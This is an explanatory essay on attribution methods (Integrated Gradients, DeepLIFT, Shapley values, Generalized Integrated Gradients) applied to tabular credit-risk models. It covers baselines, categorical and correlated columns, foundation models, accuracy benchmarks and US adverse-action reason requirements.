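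The next example compares a self-employed applicant who has another loan with an employed baseline who has none. At the midpoint of the straight path, all three columns are 0.5. The outer ReLU outputs 0.5 and the risk score is 1.25, higher than any real applicant's. This ReLU is active for the last two thirds of the path, so Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 to the other-loan column. The two employment columns get −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel.

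| Method | Employment (both columns) | Other loan |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Baseline Shapley, switching the employment columns separately | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Baseline Shapley, switching them together | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients attributes the whole difference in output to the other loan, a column that doesn't affect the output for any real applicant. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the other loan does affect the output for records that cannot exist. The completeness check doesn't reveal the problem, because the scores add up to 1. DeepLIFT with Rescale avoids the problem by running the network only on the two real records, where the ReLU outputs 0. Baseline Shapley values avoid it only if the software treats employment as one feature. Otherwise the software also evaluates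 applicants who are both employed and self-employed, or neither.

The example is contrived, and most trained networks probably change more smoothly between categories. But training can't correct this ReLU, because it outputs 0 for every row of data, so its weights never receive a gradient.

The straight-line path can also break other relations between columns. It preserves sums, so one-hot columns still add up to 1 and a total still equals the sum of its parts, but it does not preserve ratios. Suppose the baseline has an income of $60,000, debts of $12,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.2, while the applicant has an income of $20,000, debts of $16,000 and a ratio of 0.8. At the midpoint, the ratio column holds 0.5, but debts of $14,000 and an income of $40,000 give a ratio of 0.35. No applicant has this combination, so the network was not trained on any like it.

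### Embeddings

Many networks replace each category with an embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training. A category is a label, so there is no gradient with respect to it. The usual solution is to score the numbers in the embedding instead and add up their scores to get the category's score. Seldon's *integrated gradients* documentation, for example, shows how to select a network's embedding layer for this purpose.

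Half-values remain when a network uses embeddings. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying the one-hot columns by a table of weights, so a straight path between two one-hot records is also a straight path between their embeddings, and the category's total score is the same either way. For example, if the embedding for employed is (0, 0) and the one for self-employed is (2, 4), the midpoint is (1, 2). This could be close to the embedding for retired, and the explanation would then depend partly on how the network scores retired people. An embedding of all zeros is a common baseline for text, but in a table it may not correspond to any category.

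### Codes for missing values

The HELOC data's special codes can send the path through stranger values. Suppose that in the column for months since the last late payment, the baseline has the code −7 (most likely none in the past seven years) and the applicant was last late 12 months ago. The path from −7 to 12 first passes through negative numbers that mean nothing. Then, 37% of the way along, it reaches 0, the worst possible value, which means a late payment this month.

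Completeness still gives this column the right total if no other column changes. When other columns also change, their scores include their effects on the output for someone who has just missed a payment, although neither the baseline nor the applicant has. Replacing −7 with 84 months, as one of the earlier HELOC studies did, gives a sensible path from 84 down to 12.

The code −9, which means no record at all, has no such natural replacement. One option is to add a column that is 1 when the value is missing, fill the original cell with the column's average, and sum the two columns' scores. The path then contains half-missing cells, but it does not pass through the worst value. Using one indicator for all three codes would not distinguish having no late payments from having no record.

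### Correlated columns

Take the two near-duplicate inquiry columns in the HELOC data, a with the last seven days and b without them. For applicants with no inquiries in the past week they are equal, so any network that computes w₁·a + w₂·b with weights adding up to 1 gives these applicants the same score. With two inquiries and a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| Weights | Score for a | Score for b |
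|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 6 | −4 |

DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values all give these numbers because the network is linear. Implementation invariance does not help, because the networks give different outputs for people with inquiries in the past week. If few applicants have such inquiries, training may produce any of these weights. The scores always sum to 2, so a lender can safely report the total as one score for inquiries. Grouping works for near duplicates, but it is less clear how to group columns such as income, age and length of credit history, which are correlated but mean different things.

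Researchers disagree about whether a should get more credit than b. One view is that attributions should explain the data, so a and b, which carry nearly the same information about the applicant, should share the credit equally whatever the weights. The Shapley variant that fills in missing features from the known ones fits this view. It is meant to evaluate the network only on realistic records, and its scores change little when retraining moves weight from one column to the other. However, as in the diabetes test, it can credit a column that the network ignores.

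The other view is that attributions should explain the model. If b has a weight of zero, it contributed nothing, and correcting an error in b would not change the applicant's score. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are consistent with this view because they give such a column an attribution of zero. The drawback is that they may rely on the network's behaviour for records that do not exist.

Which view is better depends on the purpose. An economist studying why people default wants to know about the data. A lender has to explain what its network did with an application, so I think it should explain the model. But it then has to keep the comparisons as realistic as it can, for instance by using real baselines and treating each category as one feature.

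### Trees and Generalized Integrated Gradients

Lenders often use boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree tests conditions such as "more than one inquiry" and outputs a fixed number depending on the results. As a column's value changes, the model's output stays flat until the value crosses a threshold, then jumps. Integrated Gradients in its usual form therefore fails on boosted trees, as it does on a lender's cut-off decision.

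Estimating the gradient from small differences doesn't solve this. In *TreeIG*, Hentschel (2026) tried it on boosted trees that predicted house prices. Even with 1,000 points on each path, the completeness gap was 86% of the output change for the median house.

In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) extended Integrated Gradients to models with jumps. They worked at ZestFinance and were mainly interested in loan underwriting in the United States, where a lender may combine trees with neural networks and then convert the combined score to a percentile to approve a fixed share of applications. If the combination is a weighted sum, one can explain each part by its own method and add the results, but this no longer works after the conversion to percentiles, because that conversion is not linear.

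Their method follows the same straight path, but handles jumps separately:

1. Find every point where the path crosses a threshold.
2. Between these points, integrate the gradient as usual.
3. At each point, measure the jump and attribute it to the column that crossed its threshold.
4. Add up each column's scores.

Suppose a risk score equals the number of missed payments, and a tree doubles it when there are more than 1.5 inquiries. The applicant with three inquiries and two missed payments scores 4, and a clean record scores 0. Halfway along the path from the clean record to the applicant, inquiries reach 1.5 and missed payments reach 1, so the score jumps from 1 to 2. Inquiries get credit for this jump of 1. The gradient for missed payments is 1 before the jump and 2 after it, an average of 1.5, so missed payments get 2 × 1.5 = 3.

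If several columns cross thresholds at the same point, the method uses the Shapley formula to divide the jump among them, averaging over every order in which they could have crossed one at a time. Such ties can be common for categories, although Hentschel describes them as rare. If the trees split one-hot columns at 0.5 and the baseline is a real record, every one-hot column that changes crosses its threshold at the midpoint of the path. Hentschel used column averages as the baseline, which largely avoids ties because the averages of one-hot columns are fractions that usually differ.

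Merrill and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies an extended set of axioms. One of the new axioms requires scores to depend only on the model's behaviour close to the path. The proof relies on the 2017 paper's argument that Integrated Gradients is unique, so it has the same gaps as that argument. The theorem also requires each threshold to apply to a single column. It covers a network that takes a tree's output as an input, but not a tree that takes a network's score as an input, because a threshold on that score depends on many columns at once.

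In one test, they added an extra column to a simple two-column data set and trained boosted trees on three versions of the data. The column received no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was half noise and half the correct answer, and all when it was the correct answer. This result rules out gross errors, but most reasonable methods would presumably pass the test.

In their comparison of the methods at Wells Fargo, Feng and colleagues object that the approach is not very novel because it merely applies baseline Shapley values at the jumps. They are right about the jumps, since when only one column crosses, its Shapley value is the whole jump, and when several cross, Shapley's coefficients divide the jump among them. But the total scores can differ from baseline Shapley values for the whole record, because they also depend on where each jump occurs.

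| Threshold for inquiries | Method | Inquiries | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Generalized Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 3.27 |
| 1.5 | Generalized Integrated Gradients | 1 | 3 |
| 1.9 | Generalized Integrated Gradients | 1.27 | 2.73 |
| Any of these | Baseline Shapley | 1 | 3 |

All three thresholds separate applicants with one inquiry from those with two, so the three models give every real applicant the same score. Only the Shapley values are the same for all three models. This seems to me a better argument for the bank's preference than the lack of novelty. It also qualifies Hentschel's view that intermediate values are less of a problem for trees than for smooth models, which is true for a single column. Where columns interact, the position of the threshold affects how credit is divided among them.

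The path-based approach is fast, however. For models made only of trees, TreeIG adds up the jumps exactly. It explained predictions for 2,930 houses in about 0.008 seconds, compared with 0.033 seconds for TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for trees. The two methods ranked the features almost identically over the whole data set, but this does not show how often they would give different main reasons for an individual house.

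### How networks now compare with boosted trees

Until recently, a lender could avoid most questions about deep networks by using boosted trees, which usually predicted better. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. TabPFN-3, a network trained in advance on artificial tables, had the highest average AUC, 0.764. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, averaged 0.750. The networks trained separately on each data set, including TabNet and FT-Transformer, averaged less than CatBoost.

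TabPFN-3 had a small but consistent lead over trees. It had the highest AUC in 25 of 70 test runs, and CatBoost did in 4. The lead was larger with 750 borrowers (0.700 to 0.677) than with 30,000 (0.763 to 0.754). TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate in all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, so a bank would have to recalibrate it before using its probabilities.

Results on other kinds of tables are more mixed. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 data sets. Models like TabPFN matched or beat the others on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while trees and conventionally trained networks led on larger tables and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new country. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports in its technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the September 2026 version ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned combinations of plain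 multilayer networks still did best on new groups, very large tables and predicting later periods from earlier ones. Lenders always predict later periods from earlier ones, so plain networks remain a serious option for them.

| Model | Do gradients reach the raw columns? | Operations outside DeepLIFT's main rules | Methods that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | No | All splits | Baseline Shapley, TreeIG |
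| Plain multilayer network | Yes, except category labels | Usually none | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients |
| TabNet | Yes, except category labels | Masks and gates | Integrated Gradients |
| FT-Transformer | Yes, except category labels | Attention, normalization, gates | Integrated Gradients |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Only in part | Attention, normalization, ranks | Integrated Gradients from the encoded cells, baseline Shapley |

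### Plain networks, TabNet and FT-Transformer

Both methods apply directly to plain multilayer networks. Some of these networks also normalize each unit by its average and spread in the training data. After training, these numbers are fixed, so the normalization is another weighted sum.

Preprocessing usually happens in a separate program, so the gradients stop at the processed columns. This doesn't matter for standardization, which leaves the scores unchanged, but it can matter for other steps. For tables with more than 99 features, Baesens and colleagues replaced the columns with at most 99 weighted combinations of them. Gradients can pass back through these combinations to the original columns, but some of those columns hold categories coded as whole numbers, so a category's score depends on an arbitrary numbering.

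At each of several steps, TabNet computes a mask, which is a set of weights between 0 and 1, and multiplies the table's columns by it. It also uses gates, which squeeze one unit's output between 0 and 1 and multiply another unit's output by the result. The masks can help explain a prediction, but they show only how much of each column the network used, not whether the column raised or lowered the predicted risk.

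DeepLIFT's main rules do not cover products such as a mask weight times a column value, and scores based on the ordinary gradient do not add up to the change in the product, as in the earlier example of two multiplied ReLUs. Multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's starting and final values would restore completeness. For example, if a mask weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the column rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 2.2. The column's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and the mask weight's score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which add up to 2.2. A programmer could add this rule, but a lender should not assume that its software includes it.

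FT-Transformer turns every column into a vector. It multiplies a number by a learned vector and adds another, and it looks up an embedding for a category. Attention layers then compare the vectors by multiplying them together, convert the results to weights with a softmax, and use these weights to average the vectors. The weights and the vectors both depend on the applicant, so the averaging again multiplies changing quantities together. The network also normalizes each applicant's vectors by their own average and spread, so one changed column can affect every number in the vector, which a rule for functions of a single input cannot handle.

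Integrated Gradients needs no special rules for these operations, because they all have gradients. Shi, Siebes and Mehrkanoon (2025), in *Trans-XFed*, applied it to a network with attention that predicts defaults on supply chain loans from 21 features. Four lenders trained the network jointly without sharing their data, and each could compute gradients locally, so the explanations did not require sharing data either. The paper describes the usual baseline as a record of all zeros, so a lender that copied this approach would face the problems with zero described earlier. Multiplication within the network also makes the output more curved along the path, so the calculation may need more steps.

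### Models that read the training table

TabPFN's developers train it once, on a huge number of artificial tables. To score an applicant, a bank gives it the applicant's row and a table of past borrowers with known outcomes. This table is called the context. The network then predicts the applicant's outcome without changing its weights.

The first difficulty is getting gradients back to the raw columns. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), TabPFN version 2 converts categories to numbers and normalizes all features before applying attention across rows and columns. If employed is coded as 0, student as 1 and self-employed as 2, the Integrated Gradients path from employed to self-employed passes through student.

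According to Prior Labs, version 3.5 encodes each cell by first recording whether it is missing and filling any gap with the column's average in the context. It then uses the standardized value, sines and cosines of that value, and the value's rank among the context rows. The procedure treats a HELOC code such as −7 as an ordinary number, so an analyst has to convert it to a blank first.

No gradient passes through the rank, because the rank changes only in jumps. If the incomes in the context are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 200 thousand dollars, raising an applicant's income from 60 to 190 thousand does not change its rank. Integrated Gradients from the raw income therefore omits everything that the rank contributes, and using more steps does not fix this. Each jump involves a single column, so Generalized Integrated Gradients could in principle handle it, although a large context would produce many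 jumps.

Alternatively, one can start from the encoded cells and add up the scores for each column, but then the path pairs values with the wrong ranks. Halfway between incomes of $20,000 and $200,000, for example, it pairs an income of $110,000 with the rank of someone earning $40,000. Both solutions require gradients, so a bank can't use either if its interface to the model returns only predictions. It could still compute baseline Shapley values.

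The second difficulty is that the prediction depends on the context as well as on the applicant. If a bank replaces last year's borrowers in the context with this year's, the same network can give the same applicant a different score. Column scores computed with a fixed context cannot explain this change. Explaining it requires attributing the prediction to the rows of the context.

*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how much each row affects a prediction's error. Its reference is the change in error when one row is left out, which takes a separate run of the model for each row. *TICDA* instead runs the model once, takes its internal representation of every row, and fits a simple linear model to these representations. It then calculates how giving a row slightly more weight would change the linear model's error.

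They tested this on 38 data sets with contexts of up to 4,096 rows. For comparison, they also ran Integrated Gradients, with an empty row as the baseline for each context row. With the model TabDPT, the results were:

| Method | Rank correlation with leaving rows out | Finding rows with wrong labels (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Approximate Shapley values | 0.91 | 0.88 |

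The correlation may be low partly because Benihaddadene and colleagues integrated the gradients of the prediction, while the reference is based on the prediction's error. Leaving out one row also understates the importance of borrowers with near duplicates in the context, because the duplicates remain. But Integrated Gradients was also poor at finding rows with deliberately wrong labels, a test that does not depend on that reference. This may be because the integration path consists of partly empty borrower records, which the model never had to handle in training.

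*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes training a tabular foundation model to output approximate Shapley values along with its prediction. This needs no gradients at decision time, so columns of ranks or category codes would not cause problems. The scores are themselves predictions, though, and a bank would have to compare some of them with directly computed Shapley values before relying on them.

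## How accurate the scores are on tabular networks

Even with a sensible baseline and a network whose columns and layers cause no trouble, a lender still needs a way to check whether the scores are right, which is the fourth premise of the argument for transfer. Completeness is too weak a check, because DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can both satisfy it while giving different scores.

Researchers judge scores on tables by three main standards:

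| Standard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known truth in artificial data | Credit for columns that played no part in the data | Whether the network learned the rule behind the data |
| Ablation on real data | Top-ranked columns that hardly affect the output or the accuracy | Scores with the wrong sign or size |
| Agreement between methods | Whether the choice of method changes the reasons | Which method is right, and errors that the methods share |

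### The Credit Karma benchmark

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), from the US personal finance company Credit Karma, compares a new method with Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, gradient × input and LIME. The test uses artificial tables with 5,000 rows and 20 columns, whose labels come from a known rule. For each row, the rule gives each of three classes a score, a little random noise changes the scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

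| Task | Scores of the three classes | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Three different weighted sums of x1 to x5 | 92.1% |
| Sparse | sin(x1) + x2²; x3·x4 + x5; cos(x1 + x2) + x4² | 85.1% |
| Interaction | x1·x2 + x3; x4·x5 + x6; x1·x4 + x2·x5 | 84.0% |

The remaining 14 or 15 columns were pure noise. The networks had four hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 ReLUs. Katakam repeated the experiment with four random seeds, each with new data and a new network, and explained the logit of the predicted class for the test rows that the network classified correctly. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps and the average row as its baseline, while DeepSHAP averaged over 200 training rows.

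The new method modifies gradient × input. If g is the gradient at the row and x′ is the average row, the score of column j is

aj = (xj − x′j) · (gM)j

The matrix M is the average of gᵀg over the training rows, with the directions in which the gradients vary little removed. Multiplying a gradient by M strengthens the parts that are common across the training data and removes the rest.

The first measure of accuracy is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the true scores, which is 1 when both sets of scores rank the columns in the same order. The second is the share of the credit that the method gives to noise columns.

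| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.707 | 6.6% | 0.516 | 24.4% | 0.534 | 40.2% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 17.2% | 0.358 | 61.9% | 0.230 | 62.9% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.642 | 16.0% | 0.511 | 40.9% | 0.466 | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 24.5% | 0.403 | 45.3% | 0.432 | 52.6% |
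| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 29.9% | 0.400 | 46.1% | 0.431 | 53.6% |

DeepSHAP did better than Integrated Gradients on all three tasks. On the linear task, the five columns that Integrated Gradients ranked highest included an average of 3.4 of the five that mattered, compared with 4.0 for DeepSHAP and 4.6 for LIME. Giving every column equal credit would put 75% of the credit on noise columns in that task, so 24.5% is much better than chance. But a lender would not want a quarter of an explanation to be about irrelevant columns.

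### What the benchmark's truth measures

The rank correlations understate how accurate the methods are. In the linear task, 15 columns have a true score of exactly zero and tie for last place, but a method gives them 15 slightly different scores. The correlation therefore can't exceed about 0.76, even if the method ranks the other five columns perfectly. In the other tasks, the maximum is between 0.52 and 0.70 if the only columns with nonzero true scores are the two to four used in the predicted class's own score.

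The results for gradient × input suggest that the networks really used the noise columns. Katakam's true scores are gradient × input scores for the rule that generated the data. The method does the same calculation on the network, using exact gradients. So if it assigns 29.9% of the credit to noise columns, the network's output must respond to those columns near the rows being scored.

One would expect this from networks that have memorized their training data. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks classified every training row correctly, including rows whose labels the random noise had changed. They could do this only by learning patterns that the rule does not contain. Katakam attributes the errors on test rows to label noise that no model could avoid, but overfitting probably caused some of them too.

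The benchmark therefore measures how closely the scores match the rule behind the data, which can differ from how well they describe the network. This favours the new method. In the linear task, its matrix kept only two directions, the most that the differences between three weighted sums can span, so it removed most of the network's response to noise columns. A lender using the method could therefore miss that its network reacts to an irrelevant column.

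The benchmark's true scores also have the weakness that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were designed to fix. If the class score is sin(x1) + x2², with x1 = π/2 and x2 = 1, each term adds 1 more to the score than it does in the average row, where both columns are 0. Integrated Gradients applied to the exact rule would therefore give each column 1. But the slope of the sine is zero at π/2, so the true scores give all the credit to x2.

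Even in the linear task, the ground-truth scores are not quite right. They use the weights of the predicted class, but the label depends only on the differences between the three classes' sums. A column with a weight of 1.5 in all three sums could never affect the label, so the network would have no reason to use it, but the ground-truth scores would still give it credit.

The benchmark also converts all scores to absolute values, so it does not test whether a method gets the direction of an effect right. DeepSHAP used 200 baselines and Integrated Gradients used one, so DeepSHAP's lead may come from averaging over baselines, which also helped Integrated Gradients in the earlier tests of Expected Gradients.

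### Building the truth into the network

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) point out in *OpenXAI* that a network trained on an artificial table may rely on columns that are merely correlated with the relevant ones, so a correct explanation of the network would look wrong. To address this, they generate data with independent columns in well-separated clusters, where each cluster has its own set of relevant columns. They prove that the most accurate possible model must use those columns, but the proof does not cover less accurate models, which include most trained networks.

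Setting a network's weights by hand removes the need to guess which columns it uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and five other methods on such networks for tabular data. Most of the tables have ten columns and 1,000 test rows. One has ten extra columns that can cancel the effect of the others.

More than one way of dividing credit for an interaction can still be reasonable. The toy risk network is also handcrafted, and its weights don't determine whether inquiries should get 1.5 or 1.8. Such tests are most convincing when they look for clear errors, such as credit for an unused column or a score with the wrong sign.

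Tan and colleagues run a test on tables in which the true output is x1·sin(x2). A third column is random during training, but at test time it depends on the output. As in their image test, they treat any shift of credit towards it as an error. They also propose an inversion score, where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst:

IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

F measures how well the scores match the effects of changing single columns. R is the correlation between the change in a column's score and the change in the output when that column changes. R penalizes correct scores. If a network adds up separate functions of each column, the Integrated Gradients scores are correct, and changing a column changes its score by exactly as much as the output. R is then 1, so the inversion score is at least 0.71.

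### Ablation on credit tables

Katakam also ran ROAR on two real data sets. Adult Income has 45,222 people and 104 columns, and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Credit Card Default has 30,000 customers and 23 columns. ROAR ranks the columns by each method's average score over the training rows, replaces the values in the top 5% to 50% of columns with the column averages, and then retrains. Each method is measured by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better.

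| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| New method | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

On each data set, all five methods are within 0.01 of each other. Katakam concludes that they identify comparably important columns. But the test did not include a random ranking, so the five rankings could also be equally uninformative.

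The credit data are also a poor test because the original network was no more accurate than predicting "no default" for everyone. The network classified 77.4% of customers correctly. About 22% of the customers in this public data set defaulted, so predicting "no default" would be right about 78% of the time. That prediction uses no columns, yet its area would be about 0.39, higher than for any of the five methods. A fall in such a network's accuracy is weak evidence of which columns matter, and AUC would have been more informative.

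On Adult Income, removing the top-ranked 5% to 10% of columns raised accuracy from 81.5% to about 82% for every method except LIME. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks relied on correlated columns instead. Having fewer columns to overfit may also have helped.

Agarwal and colleagues used a different ablation test on networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. They rescaled all columns to run from 0 to 1, added a little random noise to the top-ranked columns, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A larger change is better.

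| Method | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Plain gradient | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| Integrated Gradients, without the last multiplication | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.101 |
| Gradient × input | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

The group computed Integrated Gradients without the usual multiplication by each column's difference from the baseline, so the scores in this table are average gradients along the path. They measure sensitivity and do not satisfy completeness. Their good results here are unsurprising, since Picard and colleagues showed that tests with random noise favour such methods. The results for HELOC and Give Me Some Credit therefore don't show that ordinary Integrated Gradients scores, which are contributions, are accurate.

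On German Credit the order is reversed, and gradient × input and Kernel SHAP do best. But that network classified only 61.5% of applicants correctly, in a data set where 70% are good risks. The HELOC network classified 73.9% correctly, in data where the two outcomes are about equally common, so its results deserve more weight.

The group also tested stability by making tiny changes to the input. On all three credit networks, the average gradient changed the least of any method's scores, relative to the size of the input change. On HELOC, its instability was 2.5 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.5 for the plain gradient, 10.4 for LIME and 11.7 for random scores. Stability is useful to a lender that wants similar applicants to get similar reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons are accurate, since a method that gave every applicant the same list would be perfectly stable.

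### How the measure affects the winner

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such comparisons depend on the choice of measure. The study used 32 data sets and three kinds of models: logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. It did not include neural networks, but it used measures that researchers also apply to DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, neither of which it tested.

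One measure, the faithfulness estimate, is the correlation between the scores and the change in output when columns change. Another, selectivity, tracks the output as the top-ranked columns are replaced one after another, and lower is better. For models with F1 scores between 70% and 75%, and cases that all three models classified correctly, the averages were:

| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Selectivity |
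|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.488 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.495 |

Feature ablation scores far higher than the other methods on the faithfulness estimate, but all the methods score about the same on selectivity. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time and records the change in output. The group points out that the faithfulness estimate does nearly the same thing, so it comes close to comparing feature ablation with itself.

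Better models did not have more reliable explanations. The number of columns seemed to matter more, and it had a correlation of 0.71 with how widely an explanation spread credit across the columns.

### DeepLIFT against Integrated Gradients

The Credit Karma benchmark and OpenXAI do not include plain DeepLIFT. Apart from the earlier Capital One and Haug studies, the comparisons of DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients cited here use non-financial tabular data.

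*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranked nine methods on ten ablation measures, using ordinary multilayer networks and a baseline of zeros. When the task was to predict age group from 2,278 health survey records, Integrated Gradients had an average rank of 2.8 and DeepLIFT 4.4. When it was to predict the sales channel for 440 customers of a wholesaler, DeepLIFT averaged 2.3 and Integrated Gradients 5.2.

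The ranks make small differences look large. On the health data, the eight existing methods scored the same to three decimal places on four of the ten measures. On another measure, Integrated Gradients scored 0.821 and DeepLIFT 0.814.

The results for Integrated Gradients match those of the plain gradient on all ten measures for the health data, and on eight for the wholesale data. The other two measures rely on sampled sets of columns, which could explain why they differ. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient normally give different scores, so the software may have a fault, and the comparison with DeepLIFT may not be valid.

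DeepFaith, a network that learns to produce explanations, came first on both tables with an average rank of 1.8. Guo and colleagues trained it towards an objective they derived from the same ten measures, so its win shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence of accuracy.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the methods on hospital records, which list diagnoses and lab results over time, much as a bank's records list transactions. They trained three networks on each of three tasks and explained about 1,000 cases per task. A method scores well on their measure if the predicted probability falls a lot when they remove the columns it ranks highly, and only a little when they remove the rest.

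Integrated Gradients beat DeepLIFT in eight of the nine combinations of network and task, and beat random scores in all nine. DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in three, all with attention networks. This fits the earlier point that DeepLIFT's main rules do not cover the multiplications in attention layers. A method designed for attention beat Integrated Gradients in four of the six combinations where it applied. The study gives lenders a good reason not to use DeepLIFT on attention networks, but little evidence about plain networks for credit data.

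### How often the methods disagree

Methods can be compared with each other without artificial data or retraining. OpenXAI's results for logistic regression come close to this. Agarwal and colleagues treat the model's coefficients as the truth and measure the fraction of top columns that each method shares with them. Plain gradients and the modified Integrated Gradients necessarily get a perfect 1.000 on all three credit tables, because in a logistic regression both are the coefficients times a factor common to all columns.

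| Share of top columns in common with the coefficients | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.197 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.195 | 0.172 | 0.140 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.954 |

The figures are averages over lists of the top-ranked columns, and the lists vary in length. Judging by the figures for random rankings, the longest lists seem to have held about a quarter of all the columns.

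Gradient × input and Kernel SHAP do hardly better than chance, and worse than chance on Give Me Some Credit. These results may understate their accuracy because, as in the earlier investment example, the two methods measure contributions, while the coefficients they are compared with measure sensitivity. For example, a column that counts late payments from 0 to 98 could have the largest coefficient in the model after rescaling. With a baseline of zero, it would still contribute nothing to the prediction for a customer with no late payments.

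So even in a model without hidden layers, a lender could give an applicant almost entirely different reasons depending on which of these two quantities it reports. The difference between the two lists doesn't make either one inaccurate.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients appear to disagree much less than Integrated Gradients and LIME do. In the Capital One study, they shared six of their top seven features, while Integrated Gradients and LIME shared only two. These are overall rankings from one network that may have been nearly linear, and they don't show how often two methods would give an individual applicant different main reasons.

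High agreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is also weaker evidence that the scores are accurate than it looks, because both can give misleading scores in the same way if they use the same badly chosen baseline.

### Running times

Katakam's times are for 1,000 test rows on one graphics processor, and those of Guo and colleagues are for single rows. In milliseconds per row:

| Method | Credit Karma network | Health survey network | Wholesale network |
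|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.01 | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| DeepSHAP | 33 | – | – |
| Kernel SHAP | – | 38 | 49 |

The studies used different settings. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps in the first column and 20 in the others. LIME used 1,000 samples in the first column but only 10 in the others, so its running time in those other columns must be mostly overhead. DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients in every column, by anywhere from about 10% to a factor of ten.

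For a million decisions, DeepSHAP would take about nine hours on Katakam's network and Integrated Gradients about 33 minutes. But DeepSHAP used 200 baselines, so it took 0.16 milliseconds per baseline for each decision, about a twelfth of the time Integrated Gradients took with a single baseline. Running Integrated Gradients in full from all 200 baselines would take about 110 hours. Expected Gradients, which computes one gradient per baseline, would take a little over two hours, but its scores would be noisier.

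Run time matters more with larger networks. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in one of their hospital tasks would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. They found Integrated Gradients 36% faster than LIME, or a little over a second per patient. At that speed, a bank with a similar network for account histories could not easily explain every transaction. A lender that explains only refused applications can easily wait a second for each, so it has little reason to choose a less suitable method to save time.

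## Using the scores as reasons for a credit decision

Lenders give refused applicants a short list of reasons, which US law requires to be accurate. A lender that derives these reasons from a network's attribution scores therefore has to decide what to compare the applicant with and whether the feature with the largest score is the right one to name.

### What the law requires

A US lender that refuses an application must state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the duty to amendments of 1976 and write that it was meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help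 applicants learn where they fell short and correct errors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, officially interprets the regulation's notice rules in *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It must disclose the principal reasons, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

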